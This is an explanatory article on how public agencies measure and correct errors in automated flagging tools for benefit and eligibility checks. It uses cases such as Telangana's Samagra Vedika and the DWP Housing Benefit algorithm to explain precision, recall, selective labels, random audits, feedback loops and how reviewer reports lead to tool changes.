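# Human feedback on automated flagging tools in public administration: false positives, overrides and tool improvement

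## How flagging tools work and how their errors are counted

Many government agencies use software to pick out cases for an official to examine more closely, such as a draft decision that may contain a legal error, a benefit claim that may be invalid, or a voter who may be ineligible. The software marks such a case with a flag, which means only that the case may contain an error or breach a rule. An official still makes the decision. The official who examines a flagged case is the reviewer, or the adjudicator if that person also decides the case or drafts the decision. Reviewers see a tool's mistakes firsthand, so their findings are an obvious source of corrections.

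Bismillah Bee, a widow in the Indian city of Hyderabad, lost her subsidised food because of one such flag. In 2016 the state of Telangana began checking applicants for food security cards with Samagra Vedika, a system that combines a resident's records from up to 30 government databases. Families that own a four-wheeled vehicle do not qualify for a card. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reports that the system mistook Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, for a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and tagged the household as owning a car.

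Officials had to consult the system before deciding on an application. They could follow its result, or override it if they gave their own reasons and evidence. In 2021 they rejected Bee's application because of the car. She says nobody came to look at the house. With help from a local non-profit, she found the car's registration number and its real owner, and took the proof to the office. The officials agreed that the match was wrong but then refused her again, this time wrongly claiming that the family's income was over the limit. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card.

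### What the tools look at

Samagra Vedika searches several databases for records of the same person and flags conflicts between those records and the person's application. Not every record carries the same reliable identity number, and names and addresses vary between databases, so the software treats two entries as one person if they are similar enough. A loose standard for similarity wrongly identifies people like Syed Ali as car owners, while a strict one misses real car owners whose names two clerks spelled differently.

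Matching can also turn up leads that no official would find by hand. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of the US Government Accountability Office, describes a comparison of health-insurance tax credits with death records. The comparison found over 58,000 dead recipients, about 0.4% of the total. In 7,000 instances, the recorded death came before the person had enrolled, which is much more suspicious than a death later in the year.

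Other tools flag people or claims for investigation. Amsterdam tried one, called Smart Check, on welfare applications from April to July 2023 and has since stopped using it. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes Smart Check as a model trained on historical data. It used 15 data points on matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. A statistical model of this kind starts from past cases and their labels (the recorded answers, which may be wrong) and finds which features tended to go with which answer. Nobody writes the pattern down as a rule, and it can be no better than the labels. Thomas warns that incorrect labels in historical data can lead to false results.

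Draft-checking tools examine officials' own work. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes Insight, which the US Social Security Administration runs on disability decisions. Insight can test whether an age-related regulation cited in a draft fits the claimant's date of birth. The Dutch institute that compensates residents of Groningen for mining damage was developing a checker for its experts' damage reports in January 2026. The Algorithm Register's *Quality-oriented testing* entry describes it as a set of business rules, which are tests that staff write by hand to find problems such as wrongly completed fields and calculation errors. Staff used to check every report in full. Under the new system the rules sort reports by risk, and some reports get a light human check or none. The institute points out that a person still controls the final decision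 on the claim. But if a report contains a mistake that no rule covers, there may be no reviewer at that stage to notice it.

An advantage of hand-written rules is that anyone can understand them. According to another Algorithm Register entry, for rules that rank incoming reports for inspectors, selection would depend too much on individual interpretation without them. Real systems often mix the techniques. In Telangana, a matching program supplied the incorrect information about the car, and a simple rule about four-wheelers was then applied to it. The rule worked as written, so an official who wanted to correct the tool would have had to know that the error was in the match.

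### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and its tool flags 500 of them. Reviewers examine all 500 and find that 200 of the flags are right. The other 300 are false positives, flags on claims with nothing wrong. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 200 out of 500, or 40%.

A false negative is a claim with a real problem that the tool did not flag. Recall is the share of all real problems that the tool flags. It can't be computed from the figures above, because they don't include the number of bad claims among the 9,500 that the tool did not flag. If there are 50, the agency had 250 bad claims in all and the tool's recall is 80%. If there are 800, recall is 20%. Precision is 40% in both cases. An agency that opens only flagged files cannot tell whether its tool's recall is 80% or 20%. This problem is known as selective labels, because labels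 exist only for the cases that someone chose to examine. The agency would have to examine some unflagged claims as well, preferably in a random audit, which selects cases by chance. Amsterdam's caseworkers could send an unflagged application to the investigators on their own initiative. That reveals some false negatives, but only among applications that a caseworker suspects.

Telangana's government said its system tagged a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify in the field all 1.9 million cards it had deleted since 2016. By July officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications received and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The Pulitzer Center treats this as a minimum for the share of cards wrongly rejected. A weaker claim would be that it is a minimum for the applications processed.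 People with a good case were probably more likely to apply, so the share among all deleted cards could be lower. However, a reviewer who finds a new ground for refusal, as Bee's did, reduces the number of approvals. The figures also don't separate cards lost to a bad match from cards lost for other reasons, so they can't be used to calculate the tool's precision.

Most tools flag a case when its score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer sound claims but misses more bad ones, and lowering it does the reverse. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the Pulitzer Center that governments have a reason to err towards flagging too many cases, because they have to justify the expense of a fraud-detection system by finding enough fraud.

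### Why most flags on rare problems are wrong

In the running example, the tool wrongly flagged 300 of more than 9,000 sound claims, or roughly 3%, but those 300 made up 60% of all its flags. This can happen because sound claims far outnumber bad ones, so a small percentage of the sound claims can be a larger number than a large percentage of the bad ones.

Take a tool that catches 90% of bad claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and run it on 10,000 claims. What happens to its precision depends on the base rate, the share of claims that really are bad:

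| Bad claims in 10,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

If the base rate is b, recall is r and the tool wrongly flags a share f of sound claims, then precision = br ÷ (br + f(1 − b)). The tool is the same in every row. In the last row it still classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, but that percentage is a poor measure here because a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

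The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied this reasoning to lie-detector tests for government employees. It assumed that 20 of 10,000 employees were serious security violators and that the test was more accurate than the council thought polygraphs could be in the field. With the threshold set to catch 16 of the 20, the test would also mark about 1,600 innocent people as deceptive, or 100 for every violator caught. The council found that the base rate affects this ratio far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold does. With the same test, a person judged deceptive had an 81% chance of being deceptive if half of those tested were guilty, and a 0.4% chance if one in 1,000 was.

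Benefit fraud can be even rarer. In spring 2025 the Social Security Administration began holding certain telephone claims for three days while it checked them for fraud, and it sent people whose claims looked suspicious to an office to prove their identity. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reported that the agency flagged under 1% of more than 110,000 claims, and that two had a high probability of being fraudulent. Even if the agency had flagged only 0.1% of the claims, or about 110, two likely frauds would be less than 2% of the flags. The check slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%, so it also delayed people whose claims were not flagged. The agency dropped the hold and said that it was refining the algorithm to flag only the claims most likely to be fraudulent.

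A flagging tool's precision may be lower in wider use than in a trial. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) justified a tool for flagging Housing Benefit claims with a pilot in which two-thirds of "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Over three years of real use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, according to official figures in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Big Brother Watch put the cost of the needless checks at about £4.4 million. A lower base rate of wrong payments in the full programme could explain the fall in precision, but so could other differences between the pilot and the programme, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

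### From a flag to a corrected tool

Correction works as a loop. The tool flags a case, a reviewer examines it and an official makes the decision. A reviewer who thinks the flag is wrong can override it, which means acting against what it suggests. The reviewer can also send the tool's owners an error report, a message that a flag was wrong or missing. The owners may then correct a record, rewrite a rule, change a threshold or retrain a model. Reviewers then examine the flags the changed tool produces.

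Amsterdam divided the human part of this loop among several people. One enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and someone from the income department made the decision. This gives staff several chances to catch a wrong flag, but it helps less if they all defer to the tool. Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to follow a tool despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what it did not flag. According to the Algorithm Register, the city prepared work instructions and training to keep staff from trusting the model's outcome too much. The refusals Bee received look like automation bias but do not clearly prove it. The officials admitted the match was wrong once she had disproved it and still refused her, so a wish to keep the rolls short could also explain their conduct.

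A tool's owners can learn of a mistake from an error report, an override or a later outcome such as an appeal. An error report is the most direct, since the reviewer can say what went wrong. It requires nothing extra from the citizen, who may never hear of the mistake if the reviewer catches it early. But a report takes a few minutes of the official's casework time and does nothing for the current case, and officials may not bother to file one. Social Security told its auditors that feedback from Insight's users had been "fairly minimal", according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019).

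Officials override a tool as part of deciding cases, but agencies can make this difficult. In Telangana, officials had to provide reasons and evidence to reject the system's result, but not to accept it. With an override, the citizen gets the right decision, perhaps after a delay and a request for more papers.

An appeal or a court case shifts most of the burden to the citizen. The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit* reports on a mother of three whom Wandsworth council took to court over £20,000 of rent arrears, after a mistaken cut to her Housing Benefit that the paper's headline links to the DWP's algorithm. The council had asked her for proof of income and more than a year of benefit calculations, and stopped her award when she did not supply them. Local Government Lawyer explains that her only remedy was to ask the council to review its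 decision for official error and to seek judicial review if it refused. Legal aid paid for the case. People without such help may give up, and then the tool's owners never hear of the mistake.

An override can correct the decision in one case without changing the tool, which runs on rules, thresholds and records that other people maintain. Unless the agency passes overrides on to those people, the same flag can return at the next check. An override recorded without a reason is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have found the flag false, found it true but too trivial to matter, or made a mistake. An accepted flag is ambiguous too, because the reviewer may have accepted it without checking carefully.

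If an official in Hyderabad had believed Bee in 2021 and approved her card, her family would have had its rice, but the system would still have linked Syed Ali to another man's car until someone removed the link. Removing it would have helped only that household. To protect other people with similar names, the program's owners would have had to change how it decides that two records belong to the same person.

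## Why reviewed flags give a partial picture of a tool's errors

Before the owners of a system like Samagra Vedika change how it matches records, they need to know how often it goes wrong and in which direction. The file of reviewed flags gives only part of this information, because it covers only some of the tool's errors and some of the file's labels may be wrong. An agency that retrains the tool on this file alone may never find the errors that the file leaves out.

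### Labels exist only where someone looked

Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective labels problem in 2017. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with the records of a microlending company. The company's loan officers refused some applicants, so it had repayment data only for the people it lent to. Testing a model stricter than the officers was easy, because the data showed whether the borrowers it would have refused had defaulted. Nobody could test a more generous model this way, because the extra applicants it would have accepted never received loans.

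In lending, the labels cover the people whom loan officers approved, whereas in flagging they cover the people whom the tool stopped. Let Y* be the true status of a claim, 1 if it has a problem and 0 if it is sound, and let Z be 1 if someone examined the claim and 0 if not. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = Z × Y*. A recorded 0 can therefore mean that the claim is sound or that nobody examined it.

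If officials examine every flagged claim and no others, Z is the same as the flag. The agency can then use its files to calculate precision, the probability that Y* = 1 given that Z = 1, but not recall, the probability that Z = 1 given that Y* = 1.

Reviewing the flags more carefully doesn't reveal how many cases a tool missed, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Their argument applies to the running example, in which reviewers examined the 500 claims flagged out of 10,000 and found 200 of the flags right. The reviewers' files would be identical whether the other 9,500 claims were all sound or all bad, so no calculation on those files can tell the two situations apart. Yet the tool's recall would be 100% in the first case and about 2% in the second.

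An analyst can narrow that range by assuming that unflagged claims resemble flagged ones with similar features. The assumption fails if cases were chosen using information missing from the records, such as an odd phone call that led a caseworker to refer a claim. When this happens, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* derives a range of possible values instead of a single figure. Another approach assumes that where experts' past decisions were consistent enough, they can stand in for the missing labels.

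The same gap appears when an agency compares a new version of its tool with the old one. Say the new version would also flag 500 of the 10,000 claims. Reviewers have already examined 380 of those and found 170 bad, but the other 120 have no label. The new version's precision is therefore between 34%, if all 120 are sound, and 58%, if all are bad. D’Amour describes bounds of this kind, which Ben-Michael and colleagues derived for comparing an algorithm with human decision-makers. The bounds are tighter if the data come from a randomised trial of two ways of deciding, because each way produces some labels that the other doesn't.

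Who bears the hidden errors depends on how the tool is used. In lending, they fall on rejected applicants who would have repaid. In benefit checks, the agency itself loses money on bad claims that go unflagged, so it has a reason to look for them. With a draft-checking tool such as Insight, though, a missed error may be a legal mistake that deprives a claimant of a benefit. Missing labels also limit comparisons between groups. An agency can compare how often it flags people in two districts without any labels, but it needs labels for unflagged cases to compare how often it misses problems there. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a disparity measured only among accepted cases is a flawed target for training a model.

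### What a random audit adds

Suppose the agency picks 475 of the 9,500 unflagged claims at random, examines them, and finds 5 with problems. It has examined one in 20 of the unflagged claims, so the agency's best estimate is that the tool missed 5 × 20 = 100 problems. The tool caught 200, so its estimated recall is 200 out of 300, or 67%.

The audit found only five missed problems, and another sample of the same size could easily have found three or eight. The 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 30 to 230 missed problems. If the tool had missed fewer than 30, an audit of this size would find five or more less than 2.5% of the time. If it had missed more than 230, the audit would find five or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. The agency can therefore reject the possibility that the tool missed 800 problems (20% recall), but not that it missed 50 (80% recall).

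A larger audit that found problems at the same rate would narrow the interval:

| Unflagged claims audited | Problems found | Missed problems (95% interval, rounded) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | 5 | 30 to 230 | 47% to 87% |
| 950 | 10 | 50 to 180 | 53% to 80% |
| 1,900 | 20 | 65 to 150 | 57% to 75% |
| 4,750 | 50 | 80 to 120 | 62% to 71% |

Auditing 1,900 claims takes almost four times as much work as reviewing all 500 flags, and still leaves recall uncertain by 18 percentage points. Whether the audit is worth the extra work depends on the decision it will inform. An agency that would scrap the tool if its recall were below 40% can stop after auditing 475 claims.

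Even an audit that finds no problems doesn't show that there are none. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's calculation, an agency that opens 299 unflagged claims and finds them all sound can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the unflagged claims are bad. Here that would mean at most 95 missed problems and a recall of at least 68%. To show with the same confidence that the tool missed fewer than ten, the agency would have to open about 2,460 claims and find them all sound. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no method of choosing which claims to open next can reduce the number of checks by more than a fixed factor. That number grows with the size of the unflagged pool divided by the number of missed problems the agency wants to rule out, so ruling out very rare errors takes many checks.

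Agencies may prefer to audit more heavily just below the flagging threshold, where they expect more misses, but then they can't simply average the results. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each case's outcome equals its score, so the true average is 0.5. If auditors examine every case above 0.5 and hardly any below it, the average among audited cases is near 0.75. An agency can correct for this by recording each claim's chance of selection and weighting each finding by the inverse of that chance. A problem found where the agency audited one claim in four counts as 4, and a problem found where it audited one in 50 counts as 50. This works only if every claim had some chance of selection.

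Staff can also use the audit findings to improve the tool, but they can't then use the same findings to measure how well the new version works. If staff read the five missed claims and write rules to catch them, the new version will do well on those five whether or not it does well on other claims. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require a fresh sample to measure the new version. Their main results also assume that the auditors label every claim correctly.

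### When the recorded label is wrong

Suppose reviewers defer to the tool and wrongly confirm one in ten of the 300 false positives. The file then shows 230 correct flags instead of 200, and recorded precision is 46% instead of 40%. Those 30 claims look the same in the file as the real problems. If an agency changed its tool and recorded precision then rose from 40% to 46%, the tool might have improved, or reviewers might have become more trusting.

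The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Telangana similarly made overriding its system more work than accepting its output, because officials who overrode it had to give reasons. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) points out that people's reviews of AI suggestions are used to train later systems. In the running example, retraining would use the 30 sound claims as examples of bad ones.

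Deference to the tool can affect the random audit too, because auditors who know that the tool did not flag a claim may read it quickly. If they overlook two of the five problems, the estimate falls from 100 missed claims to 60, and estimated recall rises from 67% to 77%. The agency can guard against this by mixing flagged and unflagged files and hiding the tool's output until the auditor has recorded a judgement.

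Wrong labels can make reviewers' correct decisions look like mistakes. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI tool. The tool was trained on the public labels of the same X-ray collection. Where the tool and the labels shared an error, students were marked right if they followed the tool and wrong if they correctly disagreed with it. Measured against the public labels, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the tool's help. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then relabelled the images. On the 27 images the panel could classify, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

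The panel called the other 23 images indeterminate, and its members often disagreed before they conferred, so its labels may not be better than the public ones. The change in scoring also removed the images that accounted for most of the apparent benefit. Even so, an agency that judges officials by how often their overrides match past decisions will mark down some who were right if past officials deferred to the tool.

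An agency can also wrongly confirm a flag when the person doesn't reply. Many checks begin with a letter asking for documents, and a person may fail to answer because the letter went to an old address or the papers are hard to get. Suppose one in five of the 500 people with flagged claims never answers, whether or not the claim is sound. Of those 100 people, 40 have bad claims and 60 have sound ones. If the agency counts no answer as a correct flag, it records 260 correct flags and a precision of 52%. Wandsworth council's mistaken Housing Benefit cut followed a request for documents, and someone reading a file that held only the outcome would think the check had found something.

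A safer record has a third category, unresolved. Among the 400 people who answered, 160 flags were right, which gives the true figure of 40%. The two figures match in this example because whether people answered was unrelated to whether their claims were sound. People with bad claims may well be less likely to answer, and then precision calculated from the 400 replies would be too low. Without any assumption about the 100 people who didn't answer, the agency can say only that precision is between 32% and 52%.

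Officials can also clear a claim they should have rejected. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) deals with this by treating every case without a confirmed fraud as unlabelled, because either nobody audited it or the audit may have missed the fraud. If a share η of frauds escapes confirmation, the chance that a case has a recorded fraud is (1 − η) times the chance that it is fraudulent. However, the method assumes that every confirmed fraud is real. Deference and silence both break that assumption, so an agency with those problems would have to remove false confirmations from its data before using the method.

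Precision measured before all the cases are closed can be wrong even when every label is correct. Suppose a tool raises 500 flags, of which 200 are right and 300 are false positives, so its true precision is 40%. If a person with a sound claim can clear it within a month by sending one document, while proving that a claim is bad takes half a year, the agency might have closed 240 false positives and 40 right flags after a month. Precision among the closed cases would be 14%. If people with bad claims tended to admit the mistake at once, while people with sound claims spent months collecting papers, the agency might instead have closed 40 false positives and 160 right flags, and precision among the closed cases would be 80%. An agency that retrains the tool or moves the threshold after the first month is therefore responding mostly to how fast each kind of case closes. To avoid this, it can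 follow all the flags from one period until nearly all of them are closed, and report the remainder as open.

### How a tool can confirm its own mistakes

When an agency retrains a tool on review findings, the tool's earlier flags help determine its new training data. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyzed how this can affect software that decides where to send police patrols.

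Their simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with probability proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, and the software records only the number of crimes found. Crimes in the unvisited area are not recorded. The model's assumptions are generous, because the officer has no prejudices and finds crime equally well in both areas.

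The researchers represent the record as an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. They draw a ball to decide where the officer goes, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. An area with more balls gets more visits, and so more chances to add balls. If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, so the record never comes to reflect the equal rates. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of black balls approaches 100%, and the officer ends up going to B practically every day.

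Ensign and colleagues then started the urn model with past incident counts from two areas of Oakland, California, and simulated new crimes using estimates of drug use. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have spent 56.7% of their time in the area with more crime, but in the simulation that share converged to 100%.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the officer is. With half the weight on such reports, the researchers' formula gives area A about 46.4% of visits in the 10% and 11% example, close to its fair share of 47.6%. The extreme result therefore depends on having no independent source of information. A benefits agency could get independent information from tip-offs and random audits, but not from appeals against flags, which come only from people the tool has already flagged. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) makes a similar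 point about PredPol, a commercial system that adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to crime. Seismographs detect earthquakes wherever they happen, but PredPol's data included incidents that police discovered where they patrolled.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding some of the records from heavily patrolled areas. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, the software drops 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally to the record, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Keeping every record but giving less weight to those from A has the same effect, and is the same method as weighting an audit by each claim's chance of selection. When they filtered the data this way in a simulation of PredPol, patrol shares fluctuated around the right figure, though individual runs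 were still noisy.

It is unclear how far this result applies to real agencies. The researchers warn that reporting and discovery vary by area and type of crime, and that the correction may fail if recorded rates don't track true ones. Their evidence also comes from simulation, as does that in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which found that patrols in a model of Baltimore were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day. The urn model also uses raw counts. A tool that divided the number of problems found by the number of checks would estimate the 10% and 11% rates correctly, provided it kept checking both areas. Many fraud models estimate a probability for each claim, so the greater danger for them is that checks on some kinds of claim stop altogether.

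Theorists call learning under these conditions "apple tasting". As *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) defines it, a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the true answer only after predicting 1. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can also choose which case to take next, much as an agency can choose which files to open.

A fixed threshold is particularly troublesome because claims below it are never reviewed, and no weighting can make up for that. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on the observed labels can end arbitrarily far from the model that full labels would give, even in a population that does not react to the tool. Put in terms of flags, their example has two kinds of claim, all of them bad. The tool selects only the rarer kind, a tenth of the total, for review. The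 model is so simple that raising the risk score of one kind lowers the score of the other. Every reviewed claim turns out bad, so retraining keeps raising the score of the rarer kind, and the other 90% of claims end up with the lowest risk score the model allows.

The example is contrived, and a more flexible model would not have to make that trade-off. But it would still have no information about the other 90%. Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each unexamined case a range for its probability of being positive and training the model against the worst case within that range. In a simulated lending system, this performed almost as well as training with every label. A random audit is one source for these ranges, although an audit that found five problems would provide little information about any particular kind of claim.

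Another remedy is to choose cases partly at random. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer whose claims had two features that raised the chance of fraud equally. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, it kept picking claims with both features at their maximum. Those claims showed the combined effect of the two features but not how much each contributed, and after 1,000 investigations its estimates of the separate effects had settled on wrong values. When the insurer instead chose claims at random, with probability proportional to predicted risk, the estimates settled on the true values. The researchers have not proved that this always works, and they note that testing it on real data would require randomly investigated claims, which insurers seldom have.

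Random selection can't correct labels that result from the agency's own actions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system whose decisions push the outcome up or down by 20%. The model is unbiased at first, but retraining moves its predictions towards the altered outcomes and away from the underlying truth. A benefits agency could produce the same effect if it responded to a flag by demanding a year's documents and then recorded any missing ones as a breach.

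Random checks burden the people selected. In the running example, 470 of the 475 people audited had sound claims, and the audit took 95 checks to find each problem, compared with 2.5 for the flags. An agency can spare most of these people by auditing the records it already holds and contacting them only if the records leave doubt, but it may then miss problems that the records don't show.

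## How reviewers' reports are turned into changes to a tool

A random audit shows how often a tool errs, but not why. To find the cause, the tool's owners depend largely on reviewers' reports.

Suppose 120 of the 300 false positives in the running example have the same cause. The tool flags a claim when someone's pay is much higher in one calendar month than in the month before, since that may mean undeclared income. But people paid every four weeks receive two payments in one month of most years, and the tool counts the second payment as a rise.

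### From a report to a release

A reviewer who clears a flagged claim sends an error report. A useful report has a reason code from a short fixed list, such as "wrong person", "old record" or "income misread", and a sentence of explanation. The tool's owners use the codes to count similar reports and the explanations to work out where to look. The reporting form should also save the tool's version number and the claim's data as they stood when the tool ran, so that the owners can reproduce the flag even if someone has since corrected the record.

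The owners then rerun the tool on the saved data. If the flag comes back, they can check each stage separately to find which one introduced the wrong fact. In Telangana, this would have led them to the match between Syed Ali and another man's car.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so a second expert should examine disputed cases without knowing what the first one concluded. If a case stays disputed, it is better to record it as unresolved than to force a label on it. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), a case study of analysts labelling data for a model, warns that people get frustrated when they have to label cases the model is unsure about, because they are likely to be unsure as well. If the two experts disagree about what the law requires, changing the tool won't help until someone with authority over the policy settles the question.

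Fifteen reports about four-weekly pay with the same code suggest a shared cause, whereas a single report could be an isolated case. Many officials never file reports, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of errors. The owners should therefore search all 500 reviewed flags for the same pattern. Here they find 130 flags on people with two payments in a month. Reviewers had cleared 120 of these flags. The other ten were right because those people had also failed to declare a real pay rise.

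Next, the owners choose a remedy and test it on stored cases. Stored flags are enough to test a change that only removes flags, because reviewers have already labelled every flag it could affect. A change that adds flags will reach claims that nobody has examined, so testing it requires new reviews. Either way, the test should include claims from a period that staff did not use to design the change. Rerunning the tool on previously fixed errors will show whether any have returned.

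Before releasing a new version, the owners can run it alongside the old one for a few weeks without acting on its output. A named person then approves the change, partly because the law may limit systems that change themselves. The owners keep the old version in case they have to restore it, and tell the reviewer what they changed or why they changed nothing. A reviewer who never hears back has little reason to take time from casework to write another report. The agency should also look for people who have already lost money because of the same error, since a new version doesn't undo their losses.

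### Choosing a remedy

Besides correcting individual records, the owners have five main options:

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a rule | A cause that staff can state exactly | Cases that the old wording handled correctly |
| Add a data check | Data that separate wrong flags from right ones | Right flags that fit the same pattern |
| Move the threshold | Labels for cases on both sides of it | Right flags with scores near the threshold |
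| Retrain the model | Many reliable labels, including some for unflagged cases | Almost any case, often for reasons that are hard to trace |
| Retire the flag | Evidence that it finds too little to be worth the checks | All detection of that problem, including any later increase |

For claimants paid every four weeks, the tool's owners could rewrite the rule to compare yearly pay instead of monthly pay, but the tool would then miss short periods of undeclared work. A narrower change is to add a data check that removes the flag if it finds two payments from the same employer 28 days apart.

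Raising the threshold would be a crude way to remove the same number of false positives. If the scores of the 500 flagged claims were unrelated to whether the flags were correct, removing 120 of the 300 false positives would also remove about 80 of the 200 correct flags. A more informative score would reduce that loss, but it would fall to ten only if almost all the lowest-scoring flags were wrong. A retrained model might learn about four-weekly pay, but it would also learn whatever mistakes reviewers had made in the other 370 cases.

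### Who should decide whether the trade is acceptable

The data check removes 120 false positives and ten correct flags. Of the 370 remaining flags, 190 are correct, so precision rises from 40% to 51%. The random audit had suggested that the tool missed about 100 bad claims. It now misses about 110 out of 300, so estimated recall falls from 67% to 63%. The audit was too small to estimate recall precisely, but the agency knows the relative loss much better. Losing ten of the 200 correct flags lowers recall by a twentieth of its old value, however many bad claims the tool was already missing.

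The check spares the agency 120 needless reviews but lets through 10 bad claims. If a needless review costs £50 and an undetected bad claim costs £400, the check saves £6,000 and loses £4,000. If a bad claim costs £700, the check loses £7,000, which is more than it saves. This calculation omits the harm of false positives to claimants, who may wait weeks for money, so an agency that considers only its own budget will remove too few flags. With a draft-checking tool, such an agency may remove too many, because a missed error may harm the claimant.

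Developers can calculate the 12 to 1 ratio, but their expertise doesn't help them decide how many needless letters are worth one overpayment. Reviewers know how much trouble wrong flags cause, but they see false positives every day and rarely see a claim the tool missed, so they may be too willing to remove flags. A fraud team with a savings target has an incentive to keep them. The decision belongs with a senior official who answers for both kinds of error. That official should hear from reviewers and claimants' representatives, then set an acceptable ratio before seeing the test results. The official could let the tool's owners approve small changes themselves, such as those that lose under 1% of correct flags, but this change loses 5% and would be too large for that.

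The agency may also be able to avoid most of the trade-off between precision and recall by checking for likely false positives before it contacts anyone or stops a payment. An official would look at the pay records of the 130 people with two payments in a month. If the official sorted them all correctly, the agency would contact 380 people, of whom 200 had bad claims. Precision would be 53%, and recall would stay at 67%. The check would require 130 short reviews in each round.

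### Learning from decisions that officials agree on

Officials' past decisions can inform changes to a tool even when nobody filed a report. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes training a tool on officials' decisions where officials agree, and on recorded outcomes everywhere else. The method is meant for ordinary records, where only one official decided each case and there is no second opinion to compare.

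The method first trains a model to predict what an official would decide, and keeps the cases where the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that decisions it gives a 95% probability happen 95% of the time, then officials did decide nearly all such cases the same way. A less certain prediction could mean that officials disagree or that the model is poor, so the method does not rely on it.

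A prediction could also be confident because one official handled every case of a certain kind. The researchers therefore estimate how each prediction would shift if one official's past cases counted slightly more in training. This calculation, called an influence function, avoids retraining the model for every official. They keep a case if many officials influence the prediction, mostly in the same direction, or if no official could change it noticeably.

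The training label is the officials' decision, D, for the cases that remain and the recorded outcome, Y, for all others. The method can therefore supply labels for a kind of case that officials always dismissed, which has no recorded outcomes because of selective labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are better on average than Y alone if D matches the truth more often than Y does among the agreed cases. Nobody can check that condition from the records.

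The researchers tested the method on emergency-department records, with 20 simulated experts deciding which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but they defined true need to include patients who were over 65 or in severe pain. They measured how often a model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A model trained on admissions scored 0.80. Models trained only on the experts' decisions scored between 0.43 and 0.55, because the experts guessed or erred about many younger patients. Models trained on the combined labels scored 0.86 in all five versions of the experiment.

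The method also withstood some kinds of prejudice. It scored 0.82 when half the experts turned away every woman, and 0.81 when all of them turned away 80% of the women who needed priority. But when every expert turned away every woman, it scored 0.60, far worse than the model that ignored the experts, because the method treats a bias they all share as knowledge. In that experiment, the difference between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the milder ones. An agency could use a shift like this as a warning, though it could also mean that the new model corrects unfairness in the old one.

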